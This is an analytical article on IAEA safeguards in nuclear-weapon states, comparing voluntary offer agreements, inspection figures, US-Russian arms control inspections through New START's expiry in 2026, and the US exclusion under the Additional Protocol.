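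Article 2 lets the IAEA choose among the listed facilities and sets no minimum, so the agency could choose none. A separate protocol lets it request design information and accounting reports from other listed facilities without making routine inspections. Once the agency selects a plant, Article 3 requires it to follow the same procedures it uses at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states. This clause matters most for commercial fairness, because it stops the United States from offering a plant and then negotiating a less strict inspection.

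The IAEA also draws different conclusions under the two agreements. In Japan it tries to detect diversion of material to nuclear explosives or to unknown purposes. In the United States, under Article 28, it tries to detect withdrawals of material that break the terms of the agreement, which permits withdrawal for weapons if Washington gives notice. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* says that the agency's yearly conclusion concerns American declarations about the selected facilities. Other governments could learn nothing about the rest of the country from a perfect record at those facilities.

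Even a breach has milder consequences on paper. If the Board determines that the United States has not complied, it may call on the country to remedy the breach, and can report the case if it fails to do so within a reasonable time. If the case reached the Security Council, the United States would still have its veto.

### The five agreements compared

Britain's agreement came into force before the American one. *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, by the British nuclear regulator ONR, says that Britain offers material and facilities in its civil fuel cycle and can withdraw them for national security reasons. ONR submits accounting reports and basic design information for every facility on offer, whether or not the IAEA has selected it. The original agreement had three parties (European Commission, 1979) because Euratom's own inspections continued alongside the IAEA's.

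In the 1980s the Soviet Union dropped its refusal to accept inspections. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985) presents the Soviet offer as "an act of good will" covering "several nuclear power stations and nuclear research reactors". That September, China surprised delegates at an IAEA conference by promising to open some civil plants to inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. By then China was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that had not submitted any civil plants.

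| State | Signed | In force | What the state offers | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | September 1976 | August 1978 | Civil material and facilities, with national security exclusions | Euratom was a party until a new agreement with the IAEA alone took over at the end of 2020 |
| United States | November 1977 | December 1980 | All facilities except those with direct national security significance | Protocol for collecting reports without routine inspection |
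| France | July 1978 | September 1981 | Material that France designates | Euratom is a party |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | February 1985 | June 1985 | Peaceful facilities that the government designates | Either side can end it on six months' notice if it considers that the purpose can no longer be served |
| China | September 1988 | September 1989 | Peaceful facilities that the government designates | No reference to the NPT; either side can end it on similar terms |

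The British and American offers cover each country's whole civil nuclear industry except what its government considers sensitive, while the French, Russian and Chinese offers cover only what each government chooses to list. China can therefore keep a power station outside its agreement by not listing it, without needing a security reason. In practice the distinction depends on good faith, since no outsider can test an American claim that a facility has national security significance.

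The Chinese text, the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), differs from the others partly because China did not join the NPT until March 1992, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *In the Nuclear Field*. It also lacks the promise in the American and Soviet agreements that the IAEA will use the same procedures as in non-nuclear-weapon states, so it gives other countries no guarantee of equal treatment at Chinese plants. It refers only to the procedures it sets out itself. Many of these repeat the standard wording, so the omission probably matters more in principle than in any particular inspection.

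### Two enrichment plants under different agreements

Uranium enrichment shows the difference because the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or, with more enrichment, material for a bomb. Japan began running a pilot centrifuge plant at Ningyo-toge in 1979, while the United States was building a much larger one at Portsmouth, Ohio.

Japan's comprehensive agreement had been in force since December 1977, so the Ningyo-toge plant came under safeguards automatically. The government had to supply the plant's design before uranium arrived, and the IAEA had to safeguard it. Portsmouth came under safeguards because Washington chose to add it to its list in July 1983 and the IAEA selected it the following month.

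Once a plant is under safeguards, the daily burden can be almost identical. Suppose a plant in each country produces 100 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent each year, along with 800 tonnes of depleted uranium, and has no larger stock on site. Both agreements measure material in "effective kilograms", which weight it by its usefulness for weapons. The product counts as 160 effective kilograms (its weight in kilograms times the square of its enrichment) and the depleted uranium as 40 (its weight times 0.00005), for a total of 200. The ceiling on routine inspection is 100 person-days plus 0.4 for each effective kilogram, or 180 person-days a year in either country. One significant quantity would be about 1.9 tonnes of the product, less than 2 per cent of a year's output.

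Inspectors at Portsmouth also made occasional unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. These were the most commercially sensitive part of the plant, and where inspectors could look for signs that the operator was enriching uranium beyond the declared level. Washington had the most reason to keep the IAEA out of these halls, so the visits suggest that inspections in the United States were more than a formality.

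The agreements also differ when a government wants to withdraw material from safeguards. The Department of Energy cancelled the Portsmouth project in June 1985. After removing the nuclear material in July, the United States took the plant off its list, and the IAEA's role there ended. The US agreement did not require the material to go to another safeguarded site. If Japan closed a plant, the uranium would stay under safeguards wherever in the country it went. The United States could also lawfully enrich its stock for weapons after notifying the IAEA, whereas Japan would violate the NPT by doing so.

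### What the offers could achieve

Safeguards in a declared weapon state are expensive and close to useless for detecting weapons programmes. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the committee of 1970 expected the United States and Britain to have as many eligible facilities as all non-nuclear-weapon states together. Inspecting every one would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. Inspecting an American reactor would have produced less information about proliferation than spending the same money almost anywhere else.

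The purpose of the American agreement, according to its preamble, was to encourage states to join the NPT by showing that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage, not to detect weapons. On this view, inspecting an American plant is useful because its manager has to stop work and open the books, as a Japanese manager does. Inspecting a plant with no foreign competitors adds little. Australia drew that conclusion in the committee and proposed full inspections only at American and British facilities that had advanced designs or mattered for international competition. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the idea. The light coverage was therefore partly a choice by the states with most reason to complain, which preferred a few relevant inspections to a much larger bill, although critics later attributed it to American privilege.

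The offers achieved their diplomatic aim, at least to the extent that all three countries joined. West Germany and Italy ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. The offers were less successful at sharing the burden of safeguards. Safeguards agreements bound all three countries from 1977, while the American agreement took effect only at the end of 1980. The commercial inconvenience to American firms then depended on how often inspectors came, and no clause guaranteed any visits. The political burden hardly changed. If a Japanese official lost track of plutonium, the country could face a finding that it might be building a bomb, whereas the same loss in the United States would be an accounting problem because the country was allowed to build one.

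## What inspectors have visited in the weapon states, 1980 to today

The voluntary offers do not guarantee any inspections, so the burden on the five nuclear-weapon states has depended on which of the offered plants the IAEA chose to inspect. It has inspected very few. In the United States, most of its visits since the 1990s have been to inspect surplus weapons material rather than the commercial plants that the allies worried about in 1967.

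### The American list in practice

In 2017, the American list of facilities eligible for inspection had close to 300 entries, according to White-Horton and Lane's *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*. About 250 came under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil plants, and 29 belonged to the Department of Energy. The list included power reactors whose owners had only applied for a licence.

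Since 1981 the IAEA has selected about 20 of these facilities and carried out more than 700 inspections at them. The total is probably above 800, because White-Horton and Lane also count 209 inspections between 1981 and 1990 and over 600 at Department of Energy facilities from 1994. In the first decade inspectors went to 14 sites: six nuclear power stations, six fuel fabrication plants, a storage facility and a centrifuge plant. This roughly matched what West Germany, Italy and Japan had asked for, since most of these plants belonged to industries that competed with their own.

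Apart from inspections of surplus weapons material, White-Horton and Lane mention only two later visits to a commercial plant, both to the Urenco enrichment plant in New Mexico, in 2014 and 2015. By December 2020, according to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, the IAEA was inspecting only one American facility, the K-Area plutonium store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It received accounting reports from the Urenco plant and three fuel fabrication plants but did not inspect those plants.

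Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands are under stricter rules than the rest of the United States. They fall within the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone, and a separate agreement requires safeguards there. White-Horton and Lane expected that 25 licence holders in the two territories would have to report their nuclear material and admit inspectors. Even a Puerto Rican licence holder with a little uranium has an obligation that the owner of a large reactor in Ohio does not.

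### Surplus weapons material under inspection

In 1994 the Department of Energy began offering the IAEA access to plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the United States had declared surplus to its defence needs. Inspectors visited storage vaults at Hanford in Washington State, Rocky Flats near Denver, the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, and a naval fuel plant in Virginia run by BWXT.

The programme shrank as the government moved or used up the material. Rocky Flats finished sending its plutonium to K-Area in December 2002, and K-Area replaced it on the eligible list. In June 2006 the BWXT plant finished diluting 50 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and it too left the list. Hanford's plutonium also went to K-Area, and inspectors carried out their last inspection at Hanford in September 2007. They last visited Y-12 in April 2009.

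These inspections covered material that had been part of a weapons programme, which no ordinary safeguards agreement would have done. At the BWXT plant, they accompanied a step that is hard to reverse, since diluted uranium needs enriching again before it can go into a bomb. The plutonium at K-Area is still plutonium, and the American agreement allows the government to withdraw it after giving notice. Inspectors can confirm that the declared quantity is in the vault, but they have no way to tell what share it forms of the country's whole stock. (The Trilateral Initiative, a separate effort with Russia, dealt with material still in secret weapon shapes.)

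### The five states in 2018

*The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), a restricted IAEA document that the blog Arms Control Law posted online, gives the fullest comparison. The table compares the report's figures for the weapon states with those for Japan, where every civil facility is under safeguards. A person-day is one inspector's day of work at a site.

| State | Facilities eligible | Facilities selected | Inspections | Person-days of inspection | Cost to the IAEA's regular budget |
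|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 292 | 1 | 4 | 19 | None (paid from voluntary contributions) |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 3 | 39 | 188 | €2.1 million |
| China | 25 | 3 | 7 | 61 | €0.9 million |
| Russia | 22 | 1 | 1 | 6 | None (paid from voluntary contributions) |
| France | 17 | 3 | 19 | 123 | €1.5 million |
| All five | 417 | 11 | 70 | 397 | €4.6 million |
| Japan | 125, all under safeguards | Not applicable | 311 | 1,375 | €18.6 million |

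Japan received more than four times as many inspections as the five weapon states combined. Inspectors spent 72 times as many person-days in Japan as in the United States, which has a far larger nuclear industry. Worldwide, the agency carried out 2,195 inspections that year, about 3 per cent of them in the weapon states.

The few selected plants, however, held about 87 tonnes of separated plutonium, 90 per cent of all the separated plutonium under IAEA safeguards. Three enrichment plants took up 290 of the 397 person-days, or about 97 each, whereas the average Japanese facility received 11. Managers of those enrichment plants could fairly complain of a heavy inspection burden. The agency had selected only one power reactor in the five countries, and it made no inspections there, only visits to check the reactor's design.

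The 2018 tables count facilities by state and by type but do not name them. In China, safeguarded facilities have included the Qinshan 1 power reactor, the small HTR-10 experimental reactor near Beijing, and a Russian-supplied centrifuge plant in Shaanxi province. The Russian facility is a store of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, a fuel reserve for countries that lose their usual supplier.

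### Figures since 2018

Worldwide, the IAEA's workload has changed little. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, including travel and rest, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA counted over 3,150 field activities in 2024. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives a total of nearly 3,000 for 2025. Both totals combine inspections, visits to check plant designs, and complementary access, which is the extra visits allowed under an Additional Protocol.

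Britain publishes the clearest national record. The *Safeguards Annual Report 2024* from ONR, the British regulator, counts 37 IAEA inspections at four facilities on two sites. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* counts 31, again at four facilities on two sites, compared with 20 on-site safeguards inspections by ONR itself. British operators must also handle paperwork, which inspection counts don't include. In 2025 ONR sent the IAEA more than a thousand accounting reports, with about half a million lines of data, covering both the plants that the agency visits and those it doesn't.

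Britain has also agreed to put another store at Sellafield under safeguards when a plant for repackaging plutonium opens there in 2028. Otherwise, plutonium now under safeguards would lose that coverage when operators moved it to the new store.

In France, the IAEA reportedly had three selected facilities out of 17 in 2024 and made ten visits totalling 61 person-days, about half its effort there in 2018. Across all five weapon states, it had ten selected facilities in both 2023 and 2024, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency.

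We can use these numbers to check roughly whether K-Area is still the only selected facility in the United States. If Britain had four of the ten facilities and France three, three remained for the United States, Russia and China. The IAEA drew a conclusion for selected facilities in all five states, so each of these three must have had exactly one. This result assumes that Britain and France count facilities as the IAEA does, but it fits the American position of 2020.

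Outsiders need such arithmetic because the IAEA doesn't publish the number of inspections, person-days or costs for each country. Its Board receives these figures in the full yearly report but releases only a general statement and some background. The statement for 2024 gives one conclusion for all five weapon states, which is that material in selected facilities had stayed in peaceful activities or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". Readers can't tell from this whether any state withdrew material, or which one did. The restricted report for 2018 gave slightly more detail. It recorded no withdrawals in France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, which implies that China had made some, as its agreement permits.

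The agency's secrecy about these details also protects non-nuclear-weapon states, but it makes the imbalance hard to measure. The public can scrutinize Britain's light but regular inspections because the country's own regulator reports them, while the numbers for China and Russia become public mainly through leaks.

### Why the agency selects so few

The 2018 report lists three considerations that guide the IAEA when it selects a facility in a weapon state. One is whether selection would meet a legal obligation under another agreement, for instance where a foreign supplier has insisted on safeguards. Another is whether inspectors could gain useful experience with new methods or equipment. A third is whether measuring and sealing nuclear material before it leaves the weapon state could reduce inspectors' work in the receiving country.

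None of these considerations is about whether the weapon state is diverting material, which fits the limited purpose of the offers. The selected plants are therefore a poor sample of the country's nuclear industry. If the agency wanted to show equal treatment, it would rotate its visits among commercial plants, as it did in the United States in the 1980s.

Limited money and staff also make it hard for the IAEA to justify sending inspectors to reactors in weapon states, such as one in Illinois. In 2018 its regular budget for safeguards was about €139 million, and it had 276 inspectors worldwide. The quantity of material under safeguards had grown by 10 per cent since 2014, and the agency warned that its finances had not kept pace. Verification in Iran alone cost €17 million from the regular budget, plus €5.1 million in voluntary contributions for checking the country's commitments under the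 2015 nuclear deal.

The funding of safeguards is less one-sided than the inspection counts. Voluntary contributions covered all the safeguards costs in the United States and Russia, while other members helped pay for inspections in Britain, France and China through the regular budget. The United States accepted very little verification at home but bore a large share of the cost, supplying €20.4 million of the €29.9 million in voluntary funds allotted to safeguards that year.

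### The demand for comprehensive safeguards

In 2025, non-aligned states, a bloc of mostly developing countries, called for comprehensive safeguards in the weapon states. This went further than the last detailed action plan, which the NPT's parties agreed on in 2010. In that plan, the parties favoured wider safeguards on peaceful plants in the weapon states, but only under the voluntary offers and as the agency's resources allowed. They left comprehensive safeguards until after nuclear weapons were eliminated.

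The 2026 Review Conference did nothing to close that gap. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. A blog post, *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), compares the successive drafts and attributes the failure largely to a paragraph on compliance. The United States insisted on naming Iran, which Iran would not accept.

The safeguards passages reproduced in the post contain no request for the weapon states to accept more inspection. They reaffirm the IAEA's role in checking obligations under Article III, paragraph 1, which binds only non-nuclear-weapon states. The first draft also described a comprehensive agreement with an Additional Protocol as the "enhanced verification standard" for a non-nuclear-weapon state, but later drafts dropped the phrase. The disagreement was therefore about how much more to ask of states that already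 accept safeguards.

### What fuller coverage would cost

The usual objection to the non-aligned proposal is that it would spend scarce money to learn almost nothing. The 2018 figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. The largest group of states with comprehensive agreements were those where the agency had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use and had streamlined its inspections. Safeguards in those states cost €78.1 million for 559 facilities, or about €140,000 per facility. At that average, safeguards at all 417 eligible facilities in the weapon states would cost €58 million a year, €54 million more than the agency was spending on them from its regular budget. The increase would equal 39 per cent of that budget. Japan's average cost gives a similar total of €62 million.

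The same method implies about 5,900 extra calendar days in the field. At the 2018 rate of about 61 days per inspector-year, the agency would need about 95 inspector-years in addition to the 223 it had.

These are probably low estimates for comprehensive safeguards. China, Russia and France list only some of their civil plants. France, for example, has 17 eligible facilities but more than 50 power reactors. If the three countries had another 150 facilities, a guess based mainly on their reactor numbers, the increase would rise to about €75 million, or more than half the budget. New cameras and measuring equipment would add to costs in the early years, and the agency could not begin with the streamlined inspections it uses in states it has studied for decades. However, some plants on the American list were never likely to need much work, which would reduce the total.

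The five governments, which are among the world's richest or most heavily armed, could afford even the higher figure. If they paid for their own inspections, the cost would not fall on poorer members. Voluntary contributions already pay for inspections in two of the five. The agency would still be short of trained inspectors, and critics could still object that a clean record at civil plants is no evidence about weapons made elsewhere. The money in the lower estimate could instead fund the agency's 2018 regular-budget work in Iran three times over.

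A narrower expansion would address the complaint about commercial equality with much less inspection effort. Inspecting ten more enrichment plants as intensively as the three selected in 2018 would take about 970 person-days a year. That would more than triple the inspection effort in the weapon states but add only about 14 per cent to the worldwide total. These plants compete with Japanese, German and Dutch ones, so an equal inspection burden would have some commercial significance. Inspectors would also gain experience they would need if the weapon states ever accepted a verified ban on producing material for bombs.

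## Inspections the superpowers accepted from each other, 1987 to 2026

The United States and Russia have let each other inspect far more than they have let the IAEA inspect. Between 1988 and 2020, with a gap of just over a year, their inspectors visited each other's missile bases, counted warheads and watched missiles being burned. In 2018 the IAEA made four inspections in the United States and one in Russia, while a treaty between them allowed each country to send 18 inspection teams to the other. Great powers have therefore accepted intrusive inspections, at least from a rival that had to accept them too.

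### Inspectors under the INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites had been enough to verify SALT I because silos don't move, but these missiles were on mobile launchers that could change position at night.

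In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at sites connected with missiles, and Moscow refused. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe how Washington later decided that it could not accept its own proposal. Critics in the government called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA recommended dropping inspections. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering access inside missile factories, while the Americans wanted inspectors only at the gates.

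The INF Treaty had several kinds of inspection. In the summer of 1988, baseline teams checked each side's declared numbers at its missile and equipment sites. Elimination teams then watched the owners burn, blow up or crush the missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Other teams confirmed that emptied bases had stopped missile work.

Short-notice inspections guarded against a secret return to those sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, gives the quota as 20 a year for the first three years, then 15, and later 10, until inspections ended in 2001. A team named its destination only after landing, and the host then had nine hours to take the team there.

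Each side could also station up to 30 monitors outside one of the other's factories, at Votkinsk in the Urals and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. Opening every canister that left the plant would have taught the Americans a great deal about the SS-25, so they instead installed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed. Soviet officials later complained that the images covered several centimetres more than the treaty allowed.

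### From START I to New START

The two countries signed START I in 1991 and brought it into force in December 1994. It extended inspections to long-range missiles, submarines and bombers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* counts four types of short-notice inspection under START I, totaling 28 inspections a year. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk until the treaty expired in December 2009.

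START I counted each missile as carrying the number of warheads assigned to its type. New START, in force from 5 February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, counting the warheads actually on each missile but only one for each bomber. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the two governments exchanged lists of how many warheads were on individual missiles, and inspectors could check these lists.

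Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged databases of their missiles, launchers, bombers and bases twice a year. Each missile and bomber had a serial number, so each side could track the other's through notifications of movements and conversions. The treaty had no permanent factory monitors, but a government had to report within 48 hours when a missile left the plant, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in the treaty's first 12 years, or nearly six a day.

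### A New START inspection step by step

Under New START, each country could make 18 inspections a year. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides them into ten Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight Type Two inspections, at places with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots and repair plants.

For a Type One inspection of a missile base, the inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten people was coming. It named the base only after the team had landed. The host then had to stop moving missiles and launchers at that base and take the inspectors there.

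When the inspectors arrived, the hosts told them how many missiles were deployed at the base and how many warheads each carried. The team chose a missile only after hearing these numbers. The hosts exposed its front section, usually with a separate cover over each warhead, so that the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the team could check it with a radiation detector. Both sides signed a report at the end.

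The inspected country had to declare its warhead numbers before inspectors chose a missile, so it could not adjust its figures to suit their choice. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random choices a year would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one such missile in a year, and a 96 per cent chance over three years. If only one missile in fifty was overloaded, the chances would be 18 and 45 per cent. Inspectors were therefore much more likely to detect large-scale cheating than a few extra warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reports that Edward Warner, the Pentagon's representative in the negotiations, told senators that the ability to uncover discrepancies would deter cheating.

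New START's supporters also argued that it provided more inspection than its lower quota suggested. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Admiral Mullen, then America's top military officer, as saying that there were "almost twice as many inspections per facility" as under START I. New START allowed 18 inspections for 35 Russian sites, and START I allowed 28 for 70, so the increase per site was only about 30 per cent. Mullen's figure is right if each Type One inspection counts as two, since it combined two of START I's inspection types.

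The two countries had carried out 328 inspections by the time visits stopped in 2020. Their combined quotas over nine years came to 324, so both had used almost every inspection available to them.

### Why both governments accepted the inspections

Both countries had the same inspection quotas and rights. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, an official table, shows that by October 2012 the United States had made 14 inspections in that treaty year and Russia had made 12. The American official Rose Gottemoeller told Air & Space Forces Magazine and other reporters that when Russia announced an inspection, the United States would announce one about a day later. A country that obstructed visiting inspectors could expect the same treatment when it next sent its own. IAEA inspections lack this deterrent because the agency has no territory that a state could inspect in return.

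Inspectors were also limited to a few checks, such as counting covered objects and reading serial numbers. They could not examine a warhead's design or wander around a base. Both governments already knew where most of the bases were, so a visit added less to an enemy's target list than it would have in 1946. Daley adds that some of these treaties rested partly on accepted parity, since neither side expected to escape the other's ability to retaliate. The United States has no such parity with most countries the IAEA inspects.

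Other states got little from these arrangements. Belgium, Britain, Italy and West Germany hosted American INF missiles, and the Netherlands had prepared a base for them. All five had to agree to admit Soviet inspectors, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect anyone. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine became parties to START I because Soviet weapons were on their territory, but New START was again limited to two parties, the United States and Russia.

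New START kept most verification results between the United States and Russia. Neither government could publish the other's detailed data without consent. Outsiders received a few totals twice a year, such as the 1,549 deployed warheads Russia declared in September 2022 and the 1,420 the United States declared. START I had made much more of the data public. A non-nuclear state trying to check whether the arsenals were shrinking could see the declared totals and the number of inspections, but not what the inspectors had found.

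### Coe and Vaynman's explanation

States could save money on weapons by verifying each other, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring has to meet two requirements that often conflict. It must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information in a war or an arms race than keep the agreement.

In the model, one state inspects another that might secretly arm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that their dispute is worth 100 in total. War today would give the inspecting state 60 and the other 30, and would destroy the remaining 10. A secret attempt at a decisive weapon would cost the second state 1 and have a one-in-ten chance of raising its payoff from 30 to 90. A tenth of that gain of 60 is 6, so the attempt is worth 5 on average after subtracting the cost.

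Avoiding war saves the two states 10, so the inspecting state can offer at most 10 as a reward for compliance. It withdraws the reward if the weapon appears or if it detects a failed attempt. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected penalty is (0.1 + 0.9*p*) × 10, which reaches 5 when *p* is about 44 per cent. The two states need inspections for a deal only if satellites can't detect failed attempts at least that often.

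The second requirement applies once there are inspections. The inspected state could expel the inspectors and try for the weapon, which would be worth about 35 to it (a tenth of 90, plus nine-tenths of 30, minus 1). It will therefore reject any deal that gives it less, which leaves at most 65 of the 100 for the inspecting state. If access good enough to catch cheating also lets inspectors learn enough about air defences or command posts to make war worth more than 65 to their government, that access is too dangerous to grant, because no division of the 100 will satisfy both sides.

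"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" tests its argument on three periods. After the First World War, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or aircraft. Limiting those would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. After 1991, inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that both hid weapons programmes and protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was working to overthrow him, so he had reason to obstruct inspectors even after the programmes had stopped. In the Cold War, a proposed missile freeze that would have required inspections failed in 1964, while SALT I succeeded once satellites could monitor compliance. The INF talks succeeded after negotiators replaced "anytime, anywhere" inspections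 with narrower ones.

The theory explains why both strong and weak states are cautious, but not why refusing inspection has different consequences for them. Britain was not punished for refusing inspection between the wars, whereas Iraq's obstruction contributed to its invasion. The problem is milder for most states under IAEA safeguards, because inspectors usually visit civil plants, but a weak state with secrets to protect cannot demand to inspect American bases in return.

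### Objections to the theory

One objection is that hostile governments want different things, and inspections cannot change that. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research group, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because America's rivals want to overturn the existing order. Coe and Vaynman would answer that intentions matter much less if monitoring catches cheating quickly. That assumes both sides would accept a deal if they could check it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* maintains that this willingness must come first. New START's later history supports that view, since Russia stopped accepting inspections in 2022 even though the procedures were no more revealing than in 2012.

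Governments may also use arms control to gain an advantage, as John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to negotiate for it, because that is cheaper than an arms race. Their reply is less convincing when the government's rival expects to win the race and will not concede in advance.

It is also hard to measure how dangerous an inspection is without relying on what leaders said about it. In the INF case, Soviet political leaders concluded that the military was resisting inspections more to hide its own waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. The risk to the Soviet Union may have been small all along, in which case the change was in the leadership. *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's later book on about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, gives domestic upheaval a larger role. When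 politics in a hostile state becomes unsettled, its rival is less sure that the state will cheat, and may risk a deal if the monitoring is strict. This helps explain the timing of the INF Treaty better than the earlier theory does, though the earlier theory better explains what inspectors could look at.

### The end of inspections, 2020 to 2026

The two governments suspended inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When Washington tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, arguing that sanctions, visa rules and airspace closures imposed over the war in Ukraine kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States, so inspections would no longer be reciprocal. On 31 January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation of the treaty, and on 21 February Putin suspended Russian participation. Moscow said it would still observe the numerical limits,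 but it stopped sending data. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two presidents had used in 2021. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (Kommersant, 2026, six months after the expiry) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

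On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement, though it noted that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts first. Inspections would be riskier for China than they were for Russia, because China's arsenal is smaller and an enemy that learned where the missiles were could destroy a larger share of them.

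As of December 2026, nothing has replaced New START's inspections, data exchanges or limits. The United States and Russia still monitor each other's missile bases by satellite, but the treaty's ban on interfering with those satellites has lapsed too.

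## The Additional Protocol and its national security exclusion, 1991 to today

While American and Soviet inspectors were counting each other's missiles, IAEA inspectors elsewhere saw mainly what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme despite its comprehensive safeguards agreement. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, note that some of this work took place at sites the IAEA was already inspecting, in buildings next to the ones its inspectors visited. The limits on access that industrial states had won in 1971 hindered the inspectors, and the agency received little information about the rest of Iraq.

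In 1997 the IAEA's members responded with the Model Additional Protocol. The United States accepted all of it but added a clause that lets the American government decide where the protocol applies.

### What the Model Additional Protocol adds

The IAEA could make some improvements under its existing agreements, such as changing when states had to submit design information. Governments disagreed about whether the other improvements required new legal powers. In 1995 Spain suggested that the existing agreements might be enough if the Board read them in light of their purpose, while Egypt wanted a narrow reading. The agency's staff preferred a new agreement with each state, because a state that granted extra access voluntarily could later withdraw it. A second volume of the history, by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), covers the protocol's six drafts and the Board's approval in May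 1997.

Under the Model Additional Protocol, a state declares much more than its nuclear material. It must report government-backed research on enrichment or reprocessing, even if the research uses no uranium or plutonium. It must also report factories that make centrifuge parts, uranium mines, exports of specialised equipment and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. For each nuclear site, it must describe the use and contents of every building, a requirement that would have covered the buildings Iraq hid.

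The drafters limited the burden on industry. The equipment lists leave out items that also have non-nuclear uses and items specific to building the bomb. An early proposal called for verifying imports and exports, but the Protocol only requires states to report them, and this duty falls mainly on the exporter.

Complementary access lets inspectors follow up on these declarations, though the IAEA may not check them "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors can go anywhere on a declared nuclear site to look for undeclared activities. They can visit research laboratories and equipment factories to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They can also ask to take environmental samples at any other location in the country. According to Kerr and Nikitin's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Congressional Research Service, 2017), the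 agency must usually give 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site, two hours can be enough, or less in exceptional cases.

To take an environmental sample, an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory examines the cloth for traces of nuclear material. This works because enrichment and reprocessing leave particles that are hard to clean away. The model also provides for wide-area sampling, which looks for traces across a whole region, but only after the Board has approved the technique. The Board had not approved it by 2004.

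### Article 1.b and managed access

The United States signed its protocol on 12 June 1998. The NRC's *Additional Protocol*, a guide for American licence holders, describes the text as nearly identical to the model. The main difference is in Article 1.b, which exempts the United States from applying the protocol where doing so would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States" or to associated locations and information. The exclusion resembles the clause in the 1977 agreement but applies to a much wider set of declarations and visits.

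As under that clause, the American government alone decides what to exclude, and the IAEA cannot challenge its choice. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) explains that the department responsible for an activity decides whether to exclude it. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, told the committee that the United States could use the exclusion "unilaterally and without explanation".

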